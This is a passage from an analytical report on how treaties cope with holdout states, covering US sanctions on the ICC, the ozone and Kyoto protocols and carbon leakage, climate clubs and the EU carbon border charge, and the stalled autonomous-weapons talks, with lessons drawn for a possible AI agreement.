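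American companies and individuals have until 7 April 2027 to end their business with the court. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that this deadline comes from a 180-day licence, which the State Department said would give the court's members time to show progress on American concerns. The United States wants the court to try only nationals of its member states.

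Other holdouts have also put pressure on the court. In December 2025 a Russian court sentenced Khan and several ICC judges to prison in their absence over the Putin warrant. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the court to lose its power over sitting heads of state, according to Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026).

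On 7 December, all 125 members responded by approving a resolution that created a contact group of up to 11 states, including the Netherlands, to seek an end to the sanctions. The group cannot make decisions for the other members, and the meeting did not adopt the American demands. Several diplomats had told van den Berg privately that the members could clarify the rule on heads of state from countries that have not joined the court. That might be a sensible legal compromise, but if the members conceded it under this threat, other governments would also learn that sanctions work.

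### Banks and software

American sanctions freeze a target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the target. They reach much further in practice, because banks everywhere depend on access to dollars and tend to drop customers who might endanger that access.

The Associated Press reported that Khan lost access to a Microsoft email account in 2025 and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. A French judge, Nicolas Guillou, told Le Monde that American companies had closed accounts of his and that he had trouble with European banks. Some American staff left, and some outside groups stopped working with the prosecutors because they feared penalties. The court paid salaries in advance and decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. It kept working, and in March 2025 it took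 custody of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines.

Sanctions on the whole court could do far more damage. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that they cut it off from dollars, financial services and technology companies. Xinhua reports that separate licences cover some IT services and the staff pension plan, so the court may not lose everything at once.

Supporters of the court have urged the European Union to use its blocking statute, which can forbid European companies to obey foreign sanctions. The EU used the statute in 2018 to try to protect trade with Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market mattered more to them.

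### Members that did not arrest

The ICC has no police, so it depends on members to arrest suspects. Some of them have let wanted people from non-parties come and go:

| Suspect | Member that failed to arrest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Omar al-Bashir, president of Sudan | South Africa, 2015 | Bashir left while a South African court was considering an arrest order |
| Omar al-Bashir | Jordan, 2017 | Jordan cited immunity; ICC judges later rejected the argument |
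| Vladimir Putin | Mongolia, 2024 | Mongolia, which relies on Russian fuel, gave Putin a state welcome |
| Osama Almasri, a Libyan police commander | Italy, 2025 | Italian police made the arrest, but a court ordered Almasri's release and a state aircraft flew him home |
| Benjamin Netanyahu | Hungary, 2025 | Hungary announced during the visit that it would leave the court |

The court can find that a member broke its obligations, but neither it nor the other members have imposed a serious penalty. In December 2025 the members held their first full session devoted to the problem.

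Members can also leave on a year's notice. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, both after the prosecutor began examining crimes there. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving immediately, which the statute does not allow. Reuters still counted 125 members in December 2026 and listed the whole EU among the court's backers, which suggests that Hungary has not completed its exit. A withdrawal does not cancel cases about crimes committed before it took effect, so the court could still take custody of Duterte.

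Even with unreliable members, a warrant restricts the person it names. Putin stayed away from summits in South Africa in 2023 and Brazil in 2025. A Kremlin aide cited the warrant as a reason for missing the Brazil summit, which makes that absence a documented case of a treaty changing what a holdout's leader did. The warrant changed Putin's travel but not Russia's conduct of the war, and there is little evidence that the court has changed how American forces fight.

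### Rules that apply to a holdout's own people

The landmine and cluster munition bans relied mainly on stigma, and the United States mostly responded by adjusting its policies or lobbying its allies. It responded to the court with measures including a law authorising force, about 100 bilateral agreements, and sanctions on judges, even though the court has never publicly charged an American. Rules that apply directly to a holdout's people have more force than stigma, but they also provoke a stronger response, sometimes before anyone has enforced them.

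An AI agreement with similar reach could fine a developer for what it does in members' territory, or prosecute its executives when they visit. It would have more leverage than the court, because AI companies have offices, customers and money in many countries, whereas Putin can stay home. It would also attract retaliation, and American officials already threaten trade penalties over European technology law. The United States could easily disrupt an inspectorate that kept its files on an American cloud service and paid its staff through banks that need dollars. The inspectorate would need other suppliers before its first serious case, but there may be no other suppliers of the most capable AI models.

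The United States could also negotiate with members one at a time, as it did over the court. It could offer chips or access to models to a government that promises not to enforce the agreement against American developers. That government could accept and remain a member, as more than 40 members of the court did.

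## Ozone and climate agreements: trade limits on outsiders and the movement of pollution

Pollution can move from countries that limit it to countries that don't. If a carbon limit makes European steel more expensive, builders can buy steel from a country with no limit, and emissions rise there instead. A holdout can therefore undo part of what a climate agreement achieves without meaning to. Landmines are different because other countries do not normally make more to replace the ones a country destroys.

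Economists measure this leakage as a fraction:

*leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the agreement ÷ cut in emissions inside it*

Leakage includes only the rise in outside emissions that the agreement causes. If members cut 100 million tonnes and factories elsewhere emit 30 million more as a result, the leakage rate is 30% and global emissions fall by only 70 million tonnes. At 100%, the rise elsewhere cancels out the members' cuts. The rate can exceed 100% if production moves to dirtier factories. It can also be negative if members develop a cleaner technology so cheap that outsiders adopt it too.

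The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, had rules to stop leakage, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, did not. Of the two, only Kyoto went ahead without the leading power, the United States, which withdrew its support in 2001. The United States had backed the Montreal Protocol and pushed other governments to accept it.

### The Montreal Protocol

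Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They drift up and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion through 2075 and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. These estimates depend heavily on the value assigned to future lives, but the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that the United States had no reason to wait for other countries.

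The biggest manufacturer, the American company DuPont, also came to support international limits in 1986, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. DuPont expected the United States to regulate CFCs anyway and wanted its foreign competitors to face the same rules. It was also well placed to sell the substitutes.

To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. The landmine ban could begin with any forty countries, however few mines they had. Under a rule like that, a group of small countries could have given up CFCs and only shifted the business to other countries. The United States used more than a quarter of the world's CFCs, so without it the ozone treaty would have needed nearly everyone else. The treaty met the threshold and took effect in January 1989.

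The treaty also limited trade with outsiders. UNEP's *Article 4*, the UN Environment Programme's copy of the original clause, shows how the limits tightened in steps:

- Within a year of the treaty taking effect, parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties.
- From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Richer parties had to count such exports as part of their own consumption, until an amendment banned these exports as well.
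- Parties also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties.

A non-party could escape these limits by showing that it followed the treaty's rules. The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. They decided in 1993 that this was impractical, because no one could tell from the finished product whether the factory had used CFCs.

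These limits kept CFC production from moving abroad to supply members' markets, and they made it expensive to stay out of the agreement. It is less clear how many countries joined because of them. Every member of the United Nations is now a party, so there is no lasting group of outsiders to compare with those that joined. There is also little evidence when a trade threat works, because nobody has to carry it out.

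South Korea's decision to join fits the trade explanation. The country was building up its own CFC production, but it also exported cars and refrigerators, and it joined in February 1992, less than a year before the export limits began. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, followed the rules anyway, apparently to protect its exports.

China and India fit the aid explanation better. Both had refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. The trade limits may have given both governments another reason to join.

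*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) cites a review of environmental treaties by the economist Scott Barrett. Barrett found that very few treaties for global public goods got countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, and the few that did included penalties from outside the treaty's subject, such as trade limits. That supports the trade explanation, though with so few successes, it is hard to separate the effect of the penalties from the effects of everything else those treaties had in common. Cheap substitutes probably mattered more than either trade limits or aid. They made it possible to help China and India for a few hundred million dollars, and they made the trade limits believable because members could do without the goods they were refusing to buy.

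### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. It set no limits for developing countries, including China and India. President Clinton's government signed it but never sent it to the Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind. In March 2001 President Bush rejected it, citing the exemption for developing countries and the cost to the American economy.

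The Kyoto Protocol had not yet taken effect. It needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, which had produced 36.1%, 63.9% remained. Any country or group with a share above 8.9%, such as Russia with 17.4%, could now block the treaty by refusing to ratify it.

By 2004 enough states had ratified, but the industrialised ones among them accounted for only 44.2% of the emissions, so Russia could demand concessions in return for ratifying. It had already nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, in the 2001 talks on the treaty's detailed rules. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia ratified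 that November, which brought the total to 61.6%, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

Russia gave up almost nothing in return. Its target was to stay at the 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen by about a third since then because Soviet industry had collapsed, so it had no need to cut them. It could even sell its unused allowance to other countries. A participation threshold protects the first members from bearing costs alone, but it also gives bargaining power to whichever state is needed last, which after the American withdrawal was Russia.

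All 36 countries that remained bound by their first targets under the Kyoto Protocol met them, nine of them by buying emissions credits from elsewhere. Canada was on course to miss its target and withdrew. Japan and Russia refused new targets for the next period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting those targets became binding on the last day of that period.

Kyoto had little visible effect on the United States, which stayed out of it. American emissions kept rising until the mid-2000s and then fell, mainly because of a recession and because power companies replaced coal with cheap gas. California and several north-eastern states did introduce their own carbon limits, and some of their politicians cited the federal government's absence from Kyoto as a reason to act.

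### How much of the cut moved abroad

A country's territorial emissions are those released within its borders. Its carbon footprint also includes the emissions from making its imports and leaves out those from making its exports. If a country closes a steelworks and imports the steel instead, its territorial emissions fall, but its footprint may not.

Felbermayr (2018) describes the design of a study, published by Felbermayr and Rahel Aichele in 2012, that compared the two measures. It compared the years 1995 to 2000 with 2004 to 2007, in countries with and without Kyoto targets. Selection was a problem here too, because countries that expected their emissions to fall had more reason to accept a target. The study therefore used ratification of the International Criminal Court's statute, by a country and its neighbours, to predict whether that country would take on a Kyoto target. Governments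 that like joining treaties tend to join both, and joining the court does not itself change emissions. The method is clever but imperfect, since such governments might also favour other green policies.

Kyoto targets reduced territorial emissions by about 7% but had no measurable effect on carbon footprints. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points.

In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) calculated the carbon emitted in making the goods that each country sold to each other country, industry by industry, including the parts and materials in those goods. They then compared how trade changed when only one of the two partners had a Kyoto target. Countries with targets imported about 8% more carbon from countries without them, and those imports became about 3% more carbon-intensive. Aichele and Felbermayr's *Estimating the Effects of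 Kyoto on Bilateral Trade Flows Using Matching Econometrics* matched similar pairs of countries and found that a Kyoto target reduced a country's exports by 13 to 14%.

The 8% is a rise in imported carbon, not a leakage rate. The footprint result is closer to a leakage rate and, taken literally, means that imports replaced everything members cut at home, or leakage of around 100%. That is probably too pessimistic, because finding no clear effect in a study of 40 countries does not show that the effect is zero. The data also stop in 2007, before the target years began, and China's exports were surging after it joined the WTO in December 2001. Comparing importers with and without targets removes much of the effect of China's export growth, but not all of it if countries with targets turned to Chinese goods faster for other reasons. Most economic simulations of Kyoto had predicted leakage of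 5 to 20%, although one from 2005 predicted more than 100%.

Even so, these studies use records of actual trade, and their results all suggest that an agreement can make its members look cleaner while much of the pollution from making the goods they buy continues elsewhere.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Besides leakage, free-riding gives countries a reason to stay out of a climate treaty. A country that refuses to cut its emissions still enjoys the cooler climate that others pay for. Nordhaus used a simple model to show how this limits the size of a coalition.

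Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, spread equally over ten identical countries. Each country acting alone would charge its polluters only $2.50 a tonne, its own share of the damage. If four countries formed a coalition, each would count the damage to all four and charge $10.

Nordhaus assumes that the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut. If a country acting alone gets a benefit of 1 from its own cut, each member of a coalition of *m* countries gets *m*². A member that leaves gets 2(*m* − 1)² + 1, because it saves most of its own costs and still benefits from the others' cuts, although they cut somewhat less.

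| Members | Each gets by staying | One gets by leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Stays |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 16 | 19 | Leaves |
| 10 | 100 | 163 | Leaves |

Only coalitions of two or three countries are stable, no matter how many countries there are or how much damage the emissions do. With ten countries, each would get a payoff of 100 if all cooperated and 19 if none did. But as more join, each member has to make deeper cuts, and leaving becomes more tempting.

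Nordhaus then built a more realistic model with 15 regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, and started it with Kyoto's original members. In every run, cooperation collapsed completely. The real treaty did better for a while, which suggests that some governments care about more than national income, or that their targets were easy. But it lost members and ambition in roughly the way the model predicts.

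### A tariff on outsiders

The proposed solution is a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the carbon emitted in making each product. The tariff is meant to make staying out cost more than joining.

Most sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. In standard trade theory, a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the business and the country collects the revenue. Members would therefore have a selfish reason to carry out a threat to impose tariffs.

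Nordhaus gives the United States as an example, deciding whether to join a club of all the other rich countries with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. The figures are in billions of dollars a year:

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | +7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | +35.5 | −8.6 | +44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States does better by letting others pay. With one, it loses $15.6 billion on trade if it stays out and gains $36.7 billion if it joins. The gain comes from the tariffs it would then charge the remaining outsiders, so most of its incentive to join is a share of the club's income rather than avoiding the penalty.

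Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on non-members. No region joined the climate club when the tariff was zero. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2% or a little more was enough to get every region to join. At $50, this took a tariff of about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff was not enough, because complying was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff. A trade penalty can get holdouts to join a moderately costly agreement, but the same penalty is too weak if the agreement is very costly.

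Suppose joining a climate agreement would cost a holdout $10 billion a year, after counting its own benefit from a better climate, and each percentage point of tariff would cost it $3 billion a year. It would join only if the tariff were above about 3.3%, where staying out costs more than joining.

| Invented example | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Holdout's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | $0 | $10 billion | Stays out |
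| 2% tariff | $6 billion | $10 billion | Stays out |
| 4% tariff | $12 billion | $10 billion | Joins |
| 4% tariff, and the holdout retaliates | $7 billion | $10 billion | Stays out |

In the last row, the holdout puts its own tariff on the members' goods and wins back $5 billion, which makes staying out the cheaper choice again. If the members' tariff was earning them $6 billion and the retaliation costs them $9 billion, they are $3 billion worse off than before the tariff, and some will want to drop the idea. They could raise the tariff to 6%, which would cost the holdout $18 billion before retaliation, but the holdout can raise its tariff too.

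In his model of a climate club, Nordhaus assumes that governments would first amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. Those amendments would need the consent of many of the countries the tariffs are meant to punish. Nordhaus also warned that the scheme could damage the world trading system, and he presented it as an illustration more than a proposal.

In Hagen and Schneider's model, where outsiders can retaliate, trade sanctions helped only if the club was already large before introducing them and included both Europe and the United States. Even then, the damage to trade could be substantial. The club's size matters because the penalty depends on how much the holdout sells to its members. If the members in the example bought half as much from the holdout, the 4% tariff would cost it only $6 billion, and it would stay out even without retaliating. Humboldt-Universität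 zu Berlin's *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*, a summary of their later work, adds that the threat of sanctions can help stop members of a global club from leaving. Sanctions are therefore better for keeping a large club together than for expanding a small one.

Other models give more hopeful results. Christoph Böhringer and colleagues found in 2016 that trade measures could encourage cooperation even under a threat of retaliation, although Hagen, in *Trade Sanctions and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, points out that they did not test whether members would want to stay. Bourany (2024), who also considers retaliation, found that the best achievable club would combine a carbon tax of $110 a tonne with a 50% tariff on outsiders and would leave out several fossil fuel producers. That tariff is far above Nordhaus's 2 to 5%, and it is hard to picture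 any group of governments imposing it on a major trading partner over climate policy.

Threats of retaliation have already made governments back down from much smaller measures. In 2012 the European Union planned to charge airlines for the carbon emitted on flights to and from Europe. Twenty-six countries, including the United States, China and Russia, threatened to retaliate, and the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

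### The European carbon border charge

The EU tried again with heavy industry through its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which began with a reporting phase in October 2023 and has applied in full since 1 January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon emitted in making these goods, at the price European factories pay for emission permits, which was about €82 a tonne in August 2026. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the charge replaces the free permits that used to protect European factories from cheaper foreign competitors. The charge rises gradually until 2034 as the free permits are phased out.

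An importer can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. If Türkiye charges its steelmakers €20 a tonne and the European price is €80, the importer owes €60. This gives the Turkish government a reason to introduce a carbon price and keep the money itself. The European Commission's *The application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) calls the charge a catalyst for carbon pricing and reports that 80 carbon taxes and trading schemes now cover about 28% of global emissions.

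The Commission is assessing its own policy there, and many of those schemes predate the charge. China launched its national carbon market in 2021, after years of preparation, and extended it to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The European charge did not create that market, though it may well have influenced which industries China added.

There is better evidence that individual companies have changed. At the end of 2023, about 8% of import entries gave real emissions figures instead of default estimates. By mid-2025, 53% did, and for large consignments the share was above 90%. Foreign factories had started measuring their emissions because European customers needed the numbers. An early study of Indian steel exporters, which the Commission cites, found that cleaner firms had raised their prices in Europe by 2 to 3%, while the dirtiest firms' prices had fallen by about 9%. But total emissions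 might not change much if exporters send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

The charge is also much weaker than the club's tariff. Nordhaus found that charges based on the carbon in imports did little to make countries join, because most emissions come from things nobody exports, such as electricity for local use. The climate research group Sandbag estimates that American exporters would face about €351 million a year in fees once the charge is fully in force, or roughly 0.1% of what they sell to the EU. That is too little to make an American government adopt a national carbon price.

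The United States has still objected strongly. Its ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, complained that American exporters have no national carbon price to deduct, according to SteelOrbis' *US ambassador accuses EU of double standard over CBAM and Section 232*. In August 2026 he called the charge protectionism and compared it to American steel tariffs, S&P Global reported in *Brussels defends CBAM after US ambassador's protectionism claim* (2026). The Commission replied that the charge applies equally to all countries and is little or nothing for low-carbon goods.

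Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade* reported that in October the US Trade Representative began examining whether the charge and its planned expansion harm American producers. Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026) adds that the US considers the charge discriminatory. The EU had already made some concession by including vague language about flexibility in applying the charge in its trade deal with the United States. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University saw this as a change, since European officials had previously kept the subject out of trade negotiations.

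China has responded more cautiously than Russia, which brought a WTO case against the charge in 2025. As of August 2026, China had only raised concerns at the WTO. Chinese steelmakers have a practical grievance, however. Wu (2026), in *‘It’s absurd’*, reports that the paperwork often falls hardest on smaller producers with greener technology, the firms that the charge should favour.

On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the charge, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Seeks Public Feedback on Impact of EU Expansion* (2026) reports that the proposed expansion could add 417 products made from the materials already covered, starting in 2028. Also on 1 December, China's commerce ministry asked the public whether the charge breaks trade agreements or discriminates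 against Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on EU carbon border mechanism's impact on trade* (2026) gives a deadline of 31 December. A government would want answers to those questions before it retaliated or filed a complaint, though the consultation itself is not retaliation.

So far, the EU has kept the charge and is extending it despite threats from much larger emitters. It has a huge market, and it applies the same charge to its own factories, which makes the policy easier to defend. Retaliation could still change this, especially once the fees are large enough to matter.

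### When a partial agreement helps

A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, so an agreement that covers half the world's emissions is worth having as long as most of the emissions it cuts do not move to countries outside it. This movement, called leakage, is highest for goods that are easy to ship. *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance* attributes three-quarters of the leakage it found to metals, machinery and transport equipment.

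An agreement has better prospects when its members buy much of what the holdout sells and a cheap substitute keeps the cost of joining low. The ozone treaty had both advantages, and the leading power was a member. The Kyoto Protocol had none of these three advantages, and global carbon dioxide emissions in 2012 were more than 50% higher than in 1990.

An agreement can also leave things worse than before if production moves to dirtier factories, or if a trade fight costs members more than the cut in pollution was worth. Leakage can make it harder to persuade a holdout country to join later, because the industries that gained business while it stayed out will lobby against joining.

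AI development could leak in similar ways. Customers, investment and researchers can all move to a developer outside an agreement, and if that developer is less careful than those they left, the agreement has increased the danger. Trade restrictions, which some AI coalition plans include, might slow this movement if the members control something the holdout needs. But some AI risks do not add up the way emissions do. If the main danger comes from a single system far more capable than any other, an agreement that restrains nine developers out of ten may only change which company builds that system, and perhaps delay it.

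## Autonomous weapons talks and the case for leaving the consensus forum

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. One example is a drone that patrols a road and fires at anything its software classifies as a tank. Government experts agreed on a working definition in Geneva in September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons"), the definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in, but excludes attacks in which a person chooses the specific target and when to strike it.

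Campaigners have proposed the landmine strategy more directly for autonomous weapons than for any other use of AI. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, since nobody decides whom it kills. Human Rights Watch helped found both the landmine campaign and Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013. Talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same consensus forum that campaigners left to ban landmines and cluster munitions.

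### The talks in Geneva and the votes in New York

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft the "elements" of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots' research team, Automated Decision Research, records that 42 states were ready to negotiate from that draft in September 2025 and more than 70 were ready a year later.

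Supporters of a treaty have also used votes in the UN General Assembly to show how many governments agree with them:

| Year | What the resolution called for | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on governments' views | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | Finishing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 | 6 | 7 |
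| 2026 (committee vote) | Moving on to negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Russia voted against all four. The United States voted for the first two under President Biden and against the last two under President Trump. Israel abstained in 2023 but later joined the United States in voting no. India voted no only in 2023. China abstained in 2023 and 2026. The other opponents in 2026 were Belarus and North Korea, as Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

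Support held steady as the resolutions went from requesting a report to requesting negotiations, which suggests that most governments meant what they voted for. But the resolutions are not binding, and opponents could still slow the work. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that some states prevented a second round of the New York consultations.

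### The military AI summits

Middle powers have also run a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI. The United States and China both endorsed the final document of the first, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the Seoul document in 2024 but China did not, and neither endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. About 60 countries endorsed each of the earlier documents, but only 35 of the 85 countries taking part endorsed the Spanish one. Russia and Israel also refused, according to Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

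The summit documents are not enforceable, and most of their commitments are common sense, such as using AI in line with the laws of war, so a government gives up very little by endorsing one. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that countries unsure of their future relations with Washington find it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. If so, the summit also lost some of its smaller supporters because the two powers lacked interest. That would be a bad sign for any agreement that plans to start without them. By contrast, most American allies joined the landmine ban even though the United States refused to in 1997.

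### The November 2026 decision

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, and the convention's review conference met in Geneva that November to decide what came next. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Governments had very different plans:

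| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| The committee chair, from Peru | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

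The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Russia was more obstructive. It objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to talk informally, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority then bargained away its position. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the account is detailed:

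1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. During the last night, supporters offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". Then they dropped the presumption.
3. At about 2 a.m. they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding.
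4. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The experts will start work on 1 March 2027. They are to write the instrument and recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group also works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a binding result in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). That description is generous, but the new mandate does let the experts write a full text, whereas the previous one covered only its elements.

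Other governments benefited from Russia's stubbornness without taking the blame for it. According to Stanciuc, EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, and that France wanted a hybrid document. China may have been more flexible. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, lists China with Ukraine and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one.

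### Whether to leave

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to negotiate elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots had already urged governments to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol. In 2022, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had argued for leaving the forum and proposed either an independent process, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, or talks under the General Assembly, like those on nuclear weapons. In Bot Mutiny, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says treaties can be negotiated within 15 months. The landmine ban took about that long.

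A separate treaty could also restore provisions that were removed to reach consensus. The September text calls on states to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, to limit their targets and their area and time of operation, and to be able to switch them off where feasible. It also says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But the International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles. It wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

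Supportive governments have been more cautious than the campaigners. The seven states with the most ambitious plan still asked for a protocol inside the convention, although Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the convention. Public opinion is probably not holding these governments back. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94% of British respondents favoured one, though the Dutch surveys on the nuclear ban show how much such answers depend on the question.

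Kamnerdrat gives three reasons why the campaign has not repeated the success of the landmine ban:

- Landmines had visible victims, while opponents could dismiss the danger from autonomous weapons as speculative.
- The landmine campaign pulled France and Britain away from the American position. The new campaign has not persuaded any permanent member of the Security Council, or any major military developer, to prefer another forum.
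- Campaign leaders wanted to concentrate on harm to civilians and pressed allied roboticists and academics to drop their arguments about arms races and global security.

The first problem is shrinking as the weapons reach the battlefield. The third problem may have been a serious mistake, because a defence ministry is more likely to worry about an arms race than about a campaign's humanitarian message.

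Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon until 2024, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University raise a different objection, warning that UN negotiations on binding rules could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". Armies are already buying and using AI and want to know how to do so safely. If diplomats write rules without the armies' input, the rules may not fit existing systems, and armies will go on using those systems under patchy national policies.

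Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to continue the military AI summits without waiting for Washington, to worry less about whether the United States and China take part, and to use the meetings for training and practical guidance. Armies might follow this advice, but it would give a government no way to hold its army to a limit that the army found inconvenient.

Japan has a more basic reason to prefer the consensus forum. In 2024 its government told the UN that effective rules needed the participation of states with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 points out that a protocol without Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons. Finland faced the same problem with landmines and eventually left the treaty banning them.

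The forum has also banned a weapon before armies used it. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties by May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. But few armies thought they needed lasers to blind people, and the forum has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

### Ukraine and current procurement

Human pilots still control most attack drones in Ukraine. Jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link near the end of a flight, so both sides have added software that steers the drone to a target the pilot has already chosen. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Drones with this kind of software probably fall outside the September definition, because a person chooses the target and when to attack. According to ABC News, activists say that drones able to strike independently have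 appeared in only a few cases.

Horowitz and Kahn are right that a treaty could miss much of what armies do with AI. A ban on machines that select human targets, for example, would still allow strikes on targets that a pilot chose. But this narrow scope also makes the ban easier to accept now, before armies depend on the weapons it would cover. That period may be short, because a drone that can follow a chosen vehicle already has much of the technology it needs to choose one. An inspector looking at the hardware might not be able to tell whether a drone chooses its own targets.

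Ukraine's reported openness to a protocol is encouraging because few armies have more experience with these drones. But it is weak evidence of what Ukraine would do under pressure, since Ukraine joined the landmine ban and then suspended its participation during the war.

The American and Chinese militaries are moving towards more autonomy. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI, and planned to use AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", Hiebert writes. The Pentagon has also begun setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Georgetown researchers analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found work on AI that could pilot unmanned combat vehicles and find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

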